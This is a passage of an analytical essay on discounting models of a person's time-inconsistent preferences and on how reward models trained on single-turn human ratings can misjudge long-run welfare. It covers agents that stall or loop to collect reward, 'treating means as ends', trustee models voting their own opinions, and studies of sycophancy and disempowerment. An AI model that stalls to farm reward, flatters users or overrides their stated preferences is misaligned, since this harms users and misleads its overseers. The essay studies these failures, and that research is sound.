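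Bernheim and Rangel propose a related criterion based directly on choices. One option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. A sophisticated gym-goer would buy a membership that forced her to exercise, but stays home when the gym offers only an ordinary one. She could have exercised or stayed home in both cases and chose each once, so neither counts as better.

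Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst discard choices in which the person misunderstood her options. That would exclude the evenings when a student asked for solutions because she was wrong about how she learns. But someone who knowingly gives in to temptation hasn't misunderstood her options, so the analyst would keep her choices and the conflict would remain.

### Separating temptation from lasting concerns

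The constructions so far apply one set of weights to every kind of reward. Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved the results about silly and sign-flipped accounts of a person, suggests a different model in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*. His person has a lasting reward R_l and a short-term reward R_s, and at time t she values the future at the sum, over all delays τ, of

R_l(t + τ)γ_l^τ + R_s(t + τ)γ_s^τ, with γ_s smaller than γ_l.

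She plans mostly for the lasting reward because she discounts short-term rewards, such as food or drugs, more quickly with delay. When a short-term reward is close, it disrupts her plan. Each kind of discounting is exponential and would keep her choices consistent on its own, so her reversals come from combining the two.

The model can fit the gym-goer if her effort is the short-term part and her benefits are the lasting part. With γ_l = 1/2 and γ_s = 11/32, exercising is worth −1 − 5.5 + 7.5 = +1 before she buys and −16 + 15 = −1 afterwards. Hyperbolic discounting gives the same values.

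Armstrong considers several ways to make such a person consistent and finds none of them ideal. One is to *freeze* her valuation at a given moment, which amounts to keeping her first plan. In this example, freezing sends her to the gym, but the short-term weights shrink so much faster than the lasting ones that the short-term reward eventually hardly counts in the frozen objective. Ten steps in, the gym-goer's assistant would approve a session that takes 16 points of effort for a benefit of less than one point. A reader commenting under the post argues that freezing is nonetheless correct by definition, since anyone who designs a successor now will want it to pursue what she values now. That explains why her present self would choose freezing, but not why an assistant should favor that self over her later ones.

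Another fix is to *balance* the rewards by giving both the same discount rate. If both get the gym-goer's lasting rate of 1/2, exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5, so she should never join. The total is negative because balancing greatly magnifies the long-term importance of the short-term reward, in her case the effort, which Armstrong identifies as a fault of this approach.

His remaining suggestion starts from how the person sees herself. She may regard her evenings at home as a sin, an indulgence or a quirk. If she regards them as a quirk, the new objective should leave her with roughly as many of them as before, while getting her more of everything else. This seems closer to how people talk about their habits, but it can't be used to judge a single visit to the gym. It requires a record of how she usually lives and her own account of what that record means.

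### The verdicts side by side

The last column of this table gives the benefit above which exercising would win under each construction, with the other rewards unchanged.

| Construction | Lead of exercising over going home | Verdict | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted sum | +13 | Exercise | 17 |
| Present bias set to zero (δ = 2/3) | +1.7 | Exercise | 26.25 |
| First plan, made before buying | +1 | Exercise | 27 |
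| First plan, made after buying | −1 | Go home | 32 |
| Agreement of all selves | +1, −1 and +30 | None | 32 |
| Two rewards, frozen before buying | +1 | Exercise | 26 |
| Two rewards, balanced at 1/2 | −1.5 | Go home | 36 |

The result in this example depends on the benefit being 30, which is only just enough for most of the constructions that favour exercise. With a benefit of 20, only the undiscounted sum would favour going to the gym, while with 40, all of the constructions would. An assistant that doesn't know which construction is right can still act with some confidence when the benefit is very small or very large, but the constructions disagree over a wide range in between.

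### What a sum takes for granted

Any sum of utility over time treats the value of each step as independent of the other steps, which is often false. A fifth free evening in a row may be less welcome than the first, and a student may value a term of hard work differently once she has passed. An analyst can account for this by including the relevant history in each state, so that "a free evening after four others" gets its own reward. But this multiplies the number of states, and choices don't determine the level of reward for each one.

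Even that repair doesn't work for some preferences. In *Humans are not agents*, Armstrong imagines a person who doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but every year wants to live to the next. If each further year has a positive reward, a longer life always has a higher total, whatever positive weights the assistant uses. The assistant could assign negative rewards to the years after the hundredth, but that contradicts what she wants when she gets there. Her preference about her whole life isn't the sum of her yearly preferences, so adding them up gives the assistant a different objective.

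Summation also magnifies errors in the level of utility. If the assistant overrates every turn in some situation by the same amount e, the total error with discount factor g is e + ge + g²e + … = e/(1 − g). This is 10e at g = 0.9 and 100e at g = 0.99. Without discounting, the total error grows in proportion to the number of turns.

An error that is the same on every turn does no harm when the assistant compares plans of equal length that all contain it, but it matters when one plan leaves the situation and another stays. Suppose a user can finish a piece of writing now, which is worth 5 to her, or keep polishing it with the assistant indefinitely, which is worth nothing. The assistant overrates each turn of polishing by 0.1. At g = 0.9, it values polishing at 1 in total and helps her finish. At g = 0.99, it values polishing at 10 and keeps her polishing. Her choices between edits would never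 reveal the error, because it adds the same amount to every option in that situation.

Errors that vary at random from turn to turn partly cancel. If they are independent and have the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of their discounted total is 1/√(1 − g²) times that of a single turn's error, or about 7 times at g = 0.99. Systematic errors are therefore more dangerous. A smaller g limits their effect, but it also brings back the short-sightedness that the construction was meant to remove.

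An undiscounted sum also needs an end date. Without one, two plans that each bring a little pleasure every day both have infinite totals, and the assistant can't compare them. Ranking plans by their average reward per step avoids this, but over an endless future no single event affects the average, so one visit to the gym and none would tie. A fixed end date works for an examination in June but is arbitrary for an open-ended relationship. It can also reverse the ranking of plans. If the gym-goer's assistant stopped counting just before the benefits arrived, exercising would be worth −17.

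### Why should the patient self decide?

Most of these constructions favour the gym-goer's patient judgement over her impatient one. One argument for this is that more of her selves share the patient judgement. In the beta-delta model, all of a person's earlier selves agree about what she should do on a given day, and only the self who has to act that day disagrees. But that self also has to do the work. People often find it easy to approve of work that someone else will do, so it isn't obvious that the number of earlier selves should count for much.

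Gabaix and Laibson offer a better argument, because their model of noisy foresight has no impatient self. In their pothole example, swerving lowers the driver's utility by 2 and hitting the pothole lowers it by 4, but most potholes are small and lower it by only about 1. She can't see the pothole clearly from a distance and estimates, on average, that hitting it will lose her 1.3, so she stays on course and loses 4. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist" who fitted a standard discounting model to such people would recover a discount function, even though none of them discounts the future.

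If this is what is happening, an assistant that removes the discount is serving preferences that she has at every moment and would state if asked, not siding with one self against another. Gabaix and Laibson cite findings that fit this account. Monkeys behave as if they discounted by 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but show very little discounting in a foraging task with the same timing. People who get an hour to think before dividing up unpleasant work choose more patiently. Enke and colleagues find that the hyperbolic pattern is strongest among people whose choices are inconsistent and who are unsure of their own answers, as one would expect if the pattern comes partly from error.

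However, Gabaix and Laibson say that imperfect foresight exists alongside true impatience and present bias, so their model supports removing only part of the discount. The assistant also needs to know what the person expected beforehand, because dividing by the discount function can give the wrong answer. The driver's estimate moves only a tenth of the way from what she expects of potholes in general to what she sees. An assistant that thought she had shrunk the damage to a tenth would multiply her estimate by ten and conclude that the damage is 13, when it is 4.

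*Humans are not agents* raises a different difficulty. If the person who wants to die at a hundred is left to decide which of her preferences should prevail, someone else may in effect make the choice. Armstrong supposes that she has no settled view on this and that somebody else arranges her appointments. A philosopher called R. T. Long would persuade her to follow her long-term preference, and Paul Kurtz would persuade her to follow the short-term one. She will keep the view of whichever man she meets first, so the person arranging her appointments can't avoid choosing for her. An assistant often has the same influence over which considerations its user sees first.

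Armstrong doesn't conclude that such higher-order preferences are worthless. In *Learning (meta-)preferences* he proposes that an AI should model them explicitly, and he gives consistency over short periods as an example of something people want from their own decisions but don't achieve. If the student already wants to be more consistent, an assistant has a reason to help her. The case of the two philosophers is a warning against treating a view that the assistant has just prompted as if she had held it all along. (Objectives for users whose tastes the assistant changes raise further problems, which come later.)

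Sugden rejects the search for a patient self. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), he, Infante and Lecouteux argue that much of behavioural economics models a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and tries to identify and satisfy the inner agent's preferences. They see no psychological reason to expect those preferences to be consistent. Better reasoning can correct a person's false beliefs about how cake affects her health, but it doesn't determine how much she should want the cake, and even if she reasoned perfectly she might still want it more when it was in front of her. Sugden instead proposes valuing people's opportunity to get what they want at each moment, whether or not those wants are consistent over time.

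The critique is strongest when the only evidence that a preference is mistaken is that the person's preferences reversed. The gym-goer knows how tiring exercise is and how much good it does her, and discounting theory doesn't show that she is clear-headed before the purchase and confused after it. The critique is much weaker for Gabaix and Laibson's driver, who would have braked if she had seen the pothole properly. You can often find out which case applies by giving the person the relevant information. If the student keeps asking for solutions after learning how they affect her results, poor foresight is no longer a good reason to discount her choice.

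### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have a similar dispute about representatives. A *delegate* votes as the constituents would, while a *trustee* votes for what he judges to be in their interest. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that he would do the latter. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in both roles. They used GPT-4o to write profiles of a hundred fictional American voters, and asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) to vote on their behalf.

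As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the voter. In some prompts, the researchers asked for scores from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, which they added up with a weight of α^t on period t. In others, they asked for one short-term and one long-term score, which they combined as α × short + (1 − α) × long. A high α therefore means patience in the six-period formula but impatience in the two-score formula. Both formulas resemble the discounted sum, except that the model also supplies the utilities.

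Experts largely agree on five of the policies, including cutting carbon emissions and fluoridating water. On these, weighting long-term interests heavily usually moved the votes towards the experts' position. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% of voters to nearly all. GPT-4o mini was an exception. Its trustee votes were on average further from the experts' position, mainly because its answers on genetically modified food and tariffs changed with the wording.

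On contested policies, the long-term trustee votes were closer to the models' own opinions than the delegate votes were. Fulay et al. measured these opinions by asking each model whether it would support each policy, with no voter in the prompt. Claude Sonnet's delegate votes matched its own answers 57% of the time, and its long-term trustee votes matched them 72%. For GPT-4o the figures were 63% and 83%. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

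The shift varied widely across voters. Agreement with the models' opinions on contested policies rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. It rose from 54% to 76% among voters earning less than $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

On every policy with an expert consensus, the models' own opinion matched the experts', so the results would look much the same if the trustee prompts had led the models to vote by their own opinions. The two halves of the experiment therefore may not show a benefit and a cost of thinking about the long run. As Fulay and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can check whether either kind of vote served the voters, because the voters are fictional. The experiment does show that a long-run weighting gives great influence to whoever supplies the long-run utilities. Two larger models shifted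 more than their smaller counterparts on contested policies, so greater capability may not solve this problem.

This strengthens the charge of *paternalism*, overriding a person's choice for her own good. Fulay and colleagues accept that a trustee may save someone from a poor decision, but say it risks eroding her autonomy or departing from what she really values. They also worry that widespread use of trustees would concentrate power in the companies that provide the models. They think an assistant that departs from its user's expressed preferences should at least do so openly.

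This charge applies to some of the constructions more than others. Before buying a membership, a gym-goer who discounts exponentially at g = 0.5 thinks that exercising isn't worth it, and she would think the same afterwards. She has no present bias to remove, her first plan is to go home, and Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also respects that choice. Only an assistant that maximizes the undiscounted sum would send her to the gym, despite her consistent objection. Such an assistant needs a reason to think that she has misjudged the benefits, and should tell her about them before doing anything else.

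The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) recommends that online platforms rely on what users say they want. It suggests that platforms without such statements look at which accounts people follow, or survey some users and predict how the rest would answer. An assistant could likewise ask its user how much weight to give next month, and show her the setting. That would partly answer the charge of paternalism, since she would choose the weight, but the assistant would still be the one estimating how next month will go.

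## What does a reward model learn from ratings of single turns?

The constructions in the last section require an estimate of the user's short-run utility and a rule for weighting it over time. Developers of AI assistants have often used a simpler method, training the assistant against a reward model fitted to people's judgements of single replies. Whether this serves the user's long-run preferences depends on what people consider when they rate a reply.

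### From ratings to a trained assistant

The standard procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, has four steps.

1. A rater reads a conversation x and two possible replies to it, and picks the better one. In a finished product, the user may instead give a single reply a thumbs up or a score.
2. The developer assumes a rule that connects these picks to a hidden score r(x, y) for each reply y. The usual choice is the *Bradley-Terry* model, in which a rater picks y₁ over y₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))). This is the noisy-choice rule from earlier, applied to two replies.
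3. A neural network, the reward model, outputs a score for any conversation and reply. The developer adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P, where P is the probability that the rule assigns to each pick.
4. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original assistant.

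In several well-known systems, including early ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow, the last step of training treated each reply as a separate task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, so nothing after the current reply counts. The paper calls this choice unexplained, noting that people hold long conversations with these systems and that rewards are normally meant to add up over a whole task.

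Ratings of single replies can't supply the missing discount factor if they reflect only the benefit of the reply itself. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that every discount factor then fits the data equally well, because an immediate reward counts in full under all of them. The developer therefore sets the weight on later turns.

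### A constant for every conversation

The per-situation constant also applies here, with conversations as the situations. If raters always compare replies to the same conversation, the developer can add any number c(x) to the reward of every reply in conversation x without changing any of the model's predictions about which reply raters will pick.

Suppose the assistant can answer the student's homework question with a hint, which scores 1, or a finished solution, which scores 2. After the hint, she replies with her own attempt, and the best response to it scores 4. After the solution, she pastes in the next problem, and the best response to that also scores 4. Over two turns, the solution totals 6 and the hint totals 5. But if every response to her attempt scored 5 points higher, the hint would total 10 and the solution would still total 6, and the reward model would fit the comparisons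 equally well.

The network still has to output some number for each conversation. That number depends on how the network generalises from other conversations and on details of its training, and no rater has judged whether it is right. This does no harm while the assistant optimises one reply at a time, but then the assistant also ignores which conversation its reply leads to. If a developer tries to fix this by adding up scores over several turns, these arbitrary numbers start to affect which replies score best.

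Even a constant that is the same in all conversations matters if the conversations differ in length. In the 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues describe a grid task in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step doesn't change how stretches of equal length compare, but the agent now gains one point per step, so its best policy is to avoid the goal forever. The assistant in the last section that overrated each turn of polishing made the same kind of mistake.

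### What absolute ratings add

A score out of ten could help estimate these constants, because it puts replies from different conversations on one scale. If the student rates most replies after a hint 7 and most replies after a solution 4, a reward model can learn the difference, which would not show up in comparisons within each conversation.

This works only if her standards stay the same, and MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's standards shift quickly. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal by a short route without crossing some forbidden squares. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from punishments such as a mild electric shock to praise and treats. On the third run, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. If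 the dog had walked through the forbidden squares on its first two runs, participants rated the first step of this route at +9.8 on average. If it had already taken the roundabout route twice, they gave the same step −18.3, and if it had previously taken the best route, they gave it −10.8. (The last two averages did not differ significantly.)

Participants seem to have rated the step against what they expected. Similarly, a student who has received finished solutions for a month might rate a hint 4 when she would have rated it 7 before that month. Her rating would then be the benefit of the reply minus a baseline. Because the baseline varies between conversations, the ratings again include the unknown constant.

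Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that raters' preferences can also shift as they label many examples in a row, although developers treat the labels as independent. A partial remedy is to give recent ratings more weight. Knox and Stone (2014) do this in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* because they expect a trainer's standards to change during a session. This keeps the model in line with the user's current standard, but it doesn't show whether she is better off than under the old one.

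Even if a user applies the rating scale consistently, they may rate the reply and not the situation they are in when they receive it. For example, a badly prepared student may sincerely give a clear summary of the syllabus a 9 the night before the exam.

### Three readings of a rating

Suppose we could remove the shifting standards. A rating could still measure at least three different things.

- The *immediate benefit* is how good the reply is for the user in itself, which is its short-run utility.
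- The *value* is the immediate benefit plus everything she expects to follow from the reply.
- The *advantage* is the value of the reply minus the value she expected before she read it. It measures how far the reply improved or damaged her prospects.

Value and advantage differ only by what she expected beforehand, so they rank the replies in any one conversation in the same order. Comparisons between those replies therefore can't distinguish value from advantage. Immediate benefit can give a different order.

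Researchers have built learning programs around each reading. TAMER, a framework for teaching a program by live feedback, learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. This makes sense if the trainer has already considered the consequences, and MacGlashan and colleagues note that one can read TAMER's ratings as values. Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as the advantage of an action over the program's current behaviour. This fits the dog experiment, in which trainers praised the roundabout route when it was an improvement and disapproved when it wasn't.

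The most common assumption in work on comparisons is that people judge a stretch of behaviour by its *partial return*, the sum of the immediate rewards within it. Knox and colleagues (2022) instead propose *regret*, which is how much the stretch loses relative to the best course available from its starting point. For a single step, this is the advantage over optimal behaviour with the sign reversed. They illustrate the difference with two short clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because only the scrape has been penalised, but most people would surely prefer the second.

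Knox and his co-authors asked online participants to compare short stretches of driving in a simulated delivery task. Regret predicted the participants' answers better than partial return did, and reward functions fitted with the regret model led to better driving. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise reports that measures accounting for future prospects fit human comparisons better.

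These results suggest that people look ahead when they can, but the participants were judging simple tasks with visible maps and known goals. The regret model assumes that a rater can recognise the best action, which the 2022 paper acknowledges is less plausible when the rater lacks expertise. It is much harder for a student to foresee how reading a correct solution will affect her exam result than for a driver to foresee hitting a wall.

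### Two ways to use a rating wrongly

The right way to use ratings depends on which of the three quantities they measure. For example, a user might want an answer worth 10 to her. The assistant can give it at once, or stall with a reply such as an outline and a promise of more. A stalling turn is mildly annoying, so by itself it is worth −2 to her, but she expects the answer to follow and therefore values the turn at −2 + 10 = 8.

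If she rates by value, an assistant that adds up her ratings gets 10 for answering at once. If it stalls for five turns first, it gets 5 × 8 + 10 = 50, because all six ratings include the same expected answer. Her actual total is 10 when the assistant answers at once and 5 × (−2) + 10 = 0 when it stalls.

Picking the best-rated reply at each turn avoids this mistake, since 10 is higher than 8. But it causes a different mistake if she rates by immediate benefit. Suppose her request is ambiguous. The assistant can ask a clarifying question, which she rates 2, and then give an answer she rates 9. Or it can guess what she meant, which she rates 5, and then repair the result, which she rates 3. The ratings total 11 if it asks and 8 if it guesses, but an assistant that picks the best-rated reply at each turn will guess, because 5 is higher than 2.

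| Reply | Immediate benefit | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall, with the answer expected next | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| Answer at once | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ask a question, then answer | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Guess, then repair | 5 | 8 | −3 |

So an assistant should add up immediate benefits rather than values, but it should pick the reply with the highest value. Advantages are safe to use for both if they are exact.

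A user who looks ahead only a little is harder to serve than one who doesn't look ahead at all. Suppose she rates each reply at its immediate benefit plus β times the value of what follows. She then rates a stalling turn at −2 + 10β, so adding up her ratings rewards stalling when β is above 0.2. She rates the question at 2 + 9β and the guess at 5 + 3β, so picking the best-rated reply leads to the guess when β is below 0.5. If her β is between 0.2 and 0.5, each method fails in one of the two examples. At β = 0.3, for instance, she rates the stall at 1, the question at 4.7 and the guess at 5.9.

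A developer who knew β could recover the immediate benefits by working backwards from the last turn. The answer to the clarified question is the last turn, so its rating of 9 is all immediate benefit. The clarifying question's immediate benefit is then 4.7 − 0.3 × 9 = 2. But this method requires absolute ratings on a stable scale, and β is hard to estimate even from carefully chosen data.

### Stalling in practice

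Knox and Stone observed the stalling problem in experiments with human trainers and called it the problem of "positive circuits". People tend to give more positive feedback than negative. If a task ends when the agent reaches its goal, an agent that maximizes total feedback may find a loop that earns more positive than negative feedback and keep repeating it instead of finishing.

This problem helps explain why programs that learn from human feedback have tended to discount future rewards heavily. Researchers rarely use a discount factor below 0.9 with hand-written rewards, but Knox and Stone found that earlier programs trained by people mostly used 0.7 to 0.9, and TAMER uses zero. Even 0.7 is too high in the stalling example, because one more stalling turn raises the total whenever 8 + 10g > 10, which is true for any discount factor g above 0.2.

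Knox and Stone also tried removing the end of the task, so the agent starts again after each success and can earn more feedback. This reduced the problem and, in some simple tasks, solved it, even for far-sighted agents. The stalling example suggests why. If the user comes straight back with another question, an assistant that always answers earns 10 per turn, while one that always stalls earns 8. If she goes away satisfied for a week, the assistant earns nothing during that week, so stalling earns more.

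### Why one-reply training can still work

If people's judgements reflect advantages, the usual practice of training one reply at a time is more sensible than it looks. In their later paper, Knox and colleagues argue that a model fitted to such judgements approximates the advantage relative to optimal behaviour, even if the developer believes it measures immediate reward. If the advantages are exact, the best reply in every conversation scores 0 and all others score less, so the assistant can't gain by prolonging a conversation. The same replies are also best at any discount factor. They suggest this may explain why a method with such doubtful assumptions has produced capable systems.

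A fitted model is only approximate, however, so it may score the best reply slightly above or below 0. This error is another example of the per-conversation constant. Suppose answering has a true advantage of 0 and asking another question has one of −1. If the model adds 2 to both, an assistant that sums the model's scores gets 2 for answering now, 3 for asking one question first, and 7 for asking five first.

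Across 1,080 training runs in small simulated grids, Knox and his co-authors compared agents that picked the best-scored action at each step with agents that added up the scores. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted which agent would do better, using the total score of the best loop and whether the task should end. An agent that adds up scores never finishes if some loop has a positive total, and it finishes as soon as it can if every loop has a negative one. Including steps after the end of the task in the training data, with a reward of zero, moved the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

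If ratings measure advantage over the assistant's current behaviour, as COACH assumes, then adding later ratings to the current one does no systematic harm, because the assistant's own later replies have an average advantage of zero. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) presents a variant of COACH that converges whether the trainer gives immediate rewards, advantages, or feedback about which actions match the intended policy. But these advantages go out of date as the assistant improves, so the method needs fresh ratings throughout training, whereas a reward model reuses judgements people made about an earlier version of the assistant.

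### Treating means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a reward model's scores include some of the value of what happens later, and the assistant then adds up those scores. They begin with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables better, in which case the assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice fits both explanations because it reflects the value of vegetables to her, which may come entirely from their consequences.

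Their mathematical example has three states. In the *common state*, the reward is 0. At each step, an agent that tries to leave this state succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The agent aims to maximise its average reward per step, so it should always keep moving.

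Take M = 20 and ε = 1/98, so the agent spends an average of 98 steps in the common state and a full round takes an average of 100. Going round earns an average reward of (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 per step. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives the instrumental goal a score of 1. Going round then scores (20 + 1)/100 = 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal scores 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get.

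Marklund and colleagues define the degree of conflation as the share of value mixed into the reward. With the numbers above, a mixture of about 94% true reward and 6% value is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal. They prove in their first theorem that for any fixed share, however small, the agent ends up with this worst average if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They also prove that ordinary reward learning can produce complete conflation. If people choose between single steps by immediate reward plus value, but the developer fits a model that assumes they consider only immediate reward, the fitted scores equal the value function plus a constant. As before, the agent does as badly as possible, provided M is slightly more than 1.

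The harm comes from adding up scores that already include the future, as in the stalling example. With M = 20 and ε = 1/98, the value relative to the common state is about 19.8 for the terminal goal and 18.6 for the instrumental goal. An agent that simply moved to the available state with the higher value would go on to the terminal goal.

An environment is vulnerable when it has highly rewarding states that the agent can't visit often and valuable but unrewarding states that it can visit often. The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has both, since a player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. In an earlier experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward that was high near the top of the ladder stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and his co-authors also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often start by asking a patient to resist a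 compulsion for a minute, then gradually lengthen the period. A reward model trained on professional therapists' transcripts might score the one-minute exercises highly. Since a cured patient leaves and earns the AI therapist no further score, the highest-scoring policy might be to repeat the short exercises forever.

The therapist is hypothetical, and the theorems about severe failure apply only to the three-state example. The result about complete conflation also requires comparisons that link all the states, directly or through other states. Conversations don't meet this condition if the whole transcript counts as the state, because two replies to one conversation link only the two conversations they produce. Comparisons would then determine the value of each reply only up to the per-conversation constant, and the outcome would depend on which constants the network learned. If they happened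 to make the best reply score 0 in every conversation, the scores would be advantages and adding them up would be safe.

Still, the theorem about slight conflation suggests that summing a short-sighted user's ratings may not be a reliable way to help her. In an environment with the two vulnerable features, a small amount of foresight in her ratings could be enough to make the summed objective badly wrong, even if the ratings almost entirely reflect immediate benefit.

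### Separating what people want from what they expect

A natural response is to model the immediate reward and the expected future separately. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by its *bootstrapped return*, r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T). The r terms are the rewards during the stretch, and V(s_T) is how well the person expects things to go from the state where it ends. The developer puts this sum into the Bradley-Terry rule, fits r and V together, then keeps r as the objective and discards V.

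This method lets V be wrong. In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that walls stop the robot, while the other believed it could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she valued every corner highly. They made different choices, but the program recovered the same goal from both. A model based on advantages assumes that the second person's beliefs about the environment are correct, so it would have attributed her choices to a reward she didn't have.

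This separation suits a student who wants to pass and thinks that reading a solution teaches as much as producing one. The assistant could combine her goal with better knowledge of how people learn. The method is also fairly safe to use when people don't look ahead, since it can set V to zero everywhere.

But separating the two takes a lot of data. Even with 25 states, the program needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more when expectations varied more widely. Comparing stretches that ended in the same state sped up learning, because V(s_T) then cancels.

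A more basic problem is that ratings of single replies can't, alone, separate a reply's immediate benefit from the value of what follows. The robot can reach the same square by many routes, so the program can separate the reward for a route from the value of the square. In a chat, each reply produces a different transcript, so the two always appear together. If the student rates a reply at 8, she may have enjoyed it at 8 and expected nothing further, or found it worthless in itself and expected 8 later. The rating fits both explanations equally well. A developer could get round this by treating different transcripts as the same state when, say, the student has solved the same problem and understood it equally well, but he would then have to decide which differences between the transcripts don't matter to her.

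### The two routes compared

A reward model doesn't need to predict a reply's later effects if raters have already taken them into account. The constructions from short-run utility do need such predictions, but they make the weight given to the future explicit.

| | Constructions from short-run utility | Reward model trained on single turns |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The user's choices, and predictions of where each action leads | Ratings or comparisons of replies, often pooled across many people |
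| Assumptions about the user | A known behavioural model, including her discount function; utilities that add up over time | Picks that follow the Bradley-Terry rule; one meaning for all ratings; steady standards if the ratings are absolute |
| Source of the weight on the future | The developer's choice of construction | The rater's foresight, plus any discount factor that the developer adds |
| Left undetermined | A constant per situation, and which construction is right | A constant per conversation, and how much of a rating is immediate benefit |
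| Failure when the assistant considers one reply at a time | Ignores later consequences | Prefers the guess to the clarifying question if ratings are short-sighted |
| Failure when it adds up many turns | Magnifies errors in the level of utility, and may override a consistent preference for the present | Stalls, or treats means as ends, if ratings already include the future |

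## How far do immediate ratings and long-run outcomes diverge?

Training on ratings of single replies harms a user when she gives the higher rating to the reply that serves her long-run preferences worse. The arguments so far show how this can happen, but not how often. To find out, researchers would have to give people different replies at random, collect their ratings straight away, and check weeks or months later how things turned out. This is slow and expensive, and most studies do only part of it.

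### Ratings in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real ratings. It analyses conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really her own, or act against her values. For example, a user might ask Claude to write every message to a romantic partner and send the messages unchanged. Sharma and his co-authors call this risk *disempowerment potential*, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

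The study used 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to estimate how common such conversations are. To see how users rate them, it used more than 500,000 conversations from the preceding year that had received a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A language model graded each conversation from "none" to "severe". On a test set, over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's.

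Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, and this was true for all three kinds of harm. When some harm had visibly happened, approval was still above average if the user had adopted a false belief during the conversation, but well below average if she had acted against her own values or judgement. Transcripts of the latter kind often contained regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

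So users did give lower ratings after bad outcomes, provided they had recognised the outcome by the time they rated. A user who has picked up a false belief doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, and the student who copies her homework doesn't find out until June.

The comparison has a serious weakness, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. People who come looking for confirmation may be easier to please. The pattern held within every topic, so more generous ratings for conversations about relationships can't be the whole explanation. But a reward model learns which of several replies to prefer, and these ratings don't show whether users would have preferred a more careful reply.

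Such conversations are also uncommon. The most common severe kind, in which the assistant confirms delusions or makes things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were a hundred million conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. Anthropic writes in its post on the study that the pattern mostly involves people who repeatedly seek guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions.

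These figures don't measure how often ratings mislead. Sharma and his co-authors count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Their first filter also removed purely technical conversations. So the conversations of a student who copied algebra answers for a whole term would probably have been classed as harmless.

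### Flattery and the wish to apologise

Experiments can show what a different reply would have done. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with a user or flattery. They first compared 11 language models with people who had answered similar requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that the poster did. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

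They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that researchers had instructed to take one side or the other. Immediately afterwards, participants rated the replies and said how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

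An earlier version of the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports the ratings for two of these experiments. The table shows the difference in average answers between people with the supportive assistant and people with the critical one.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
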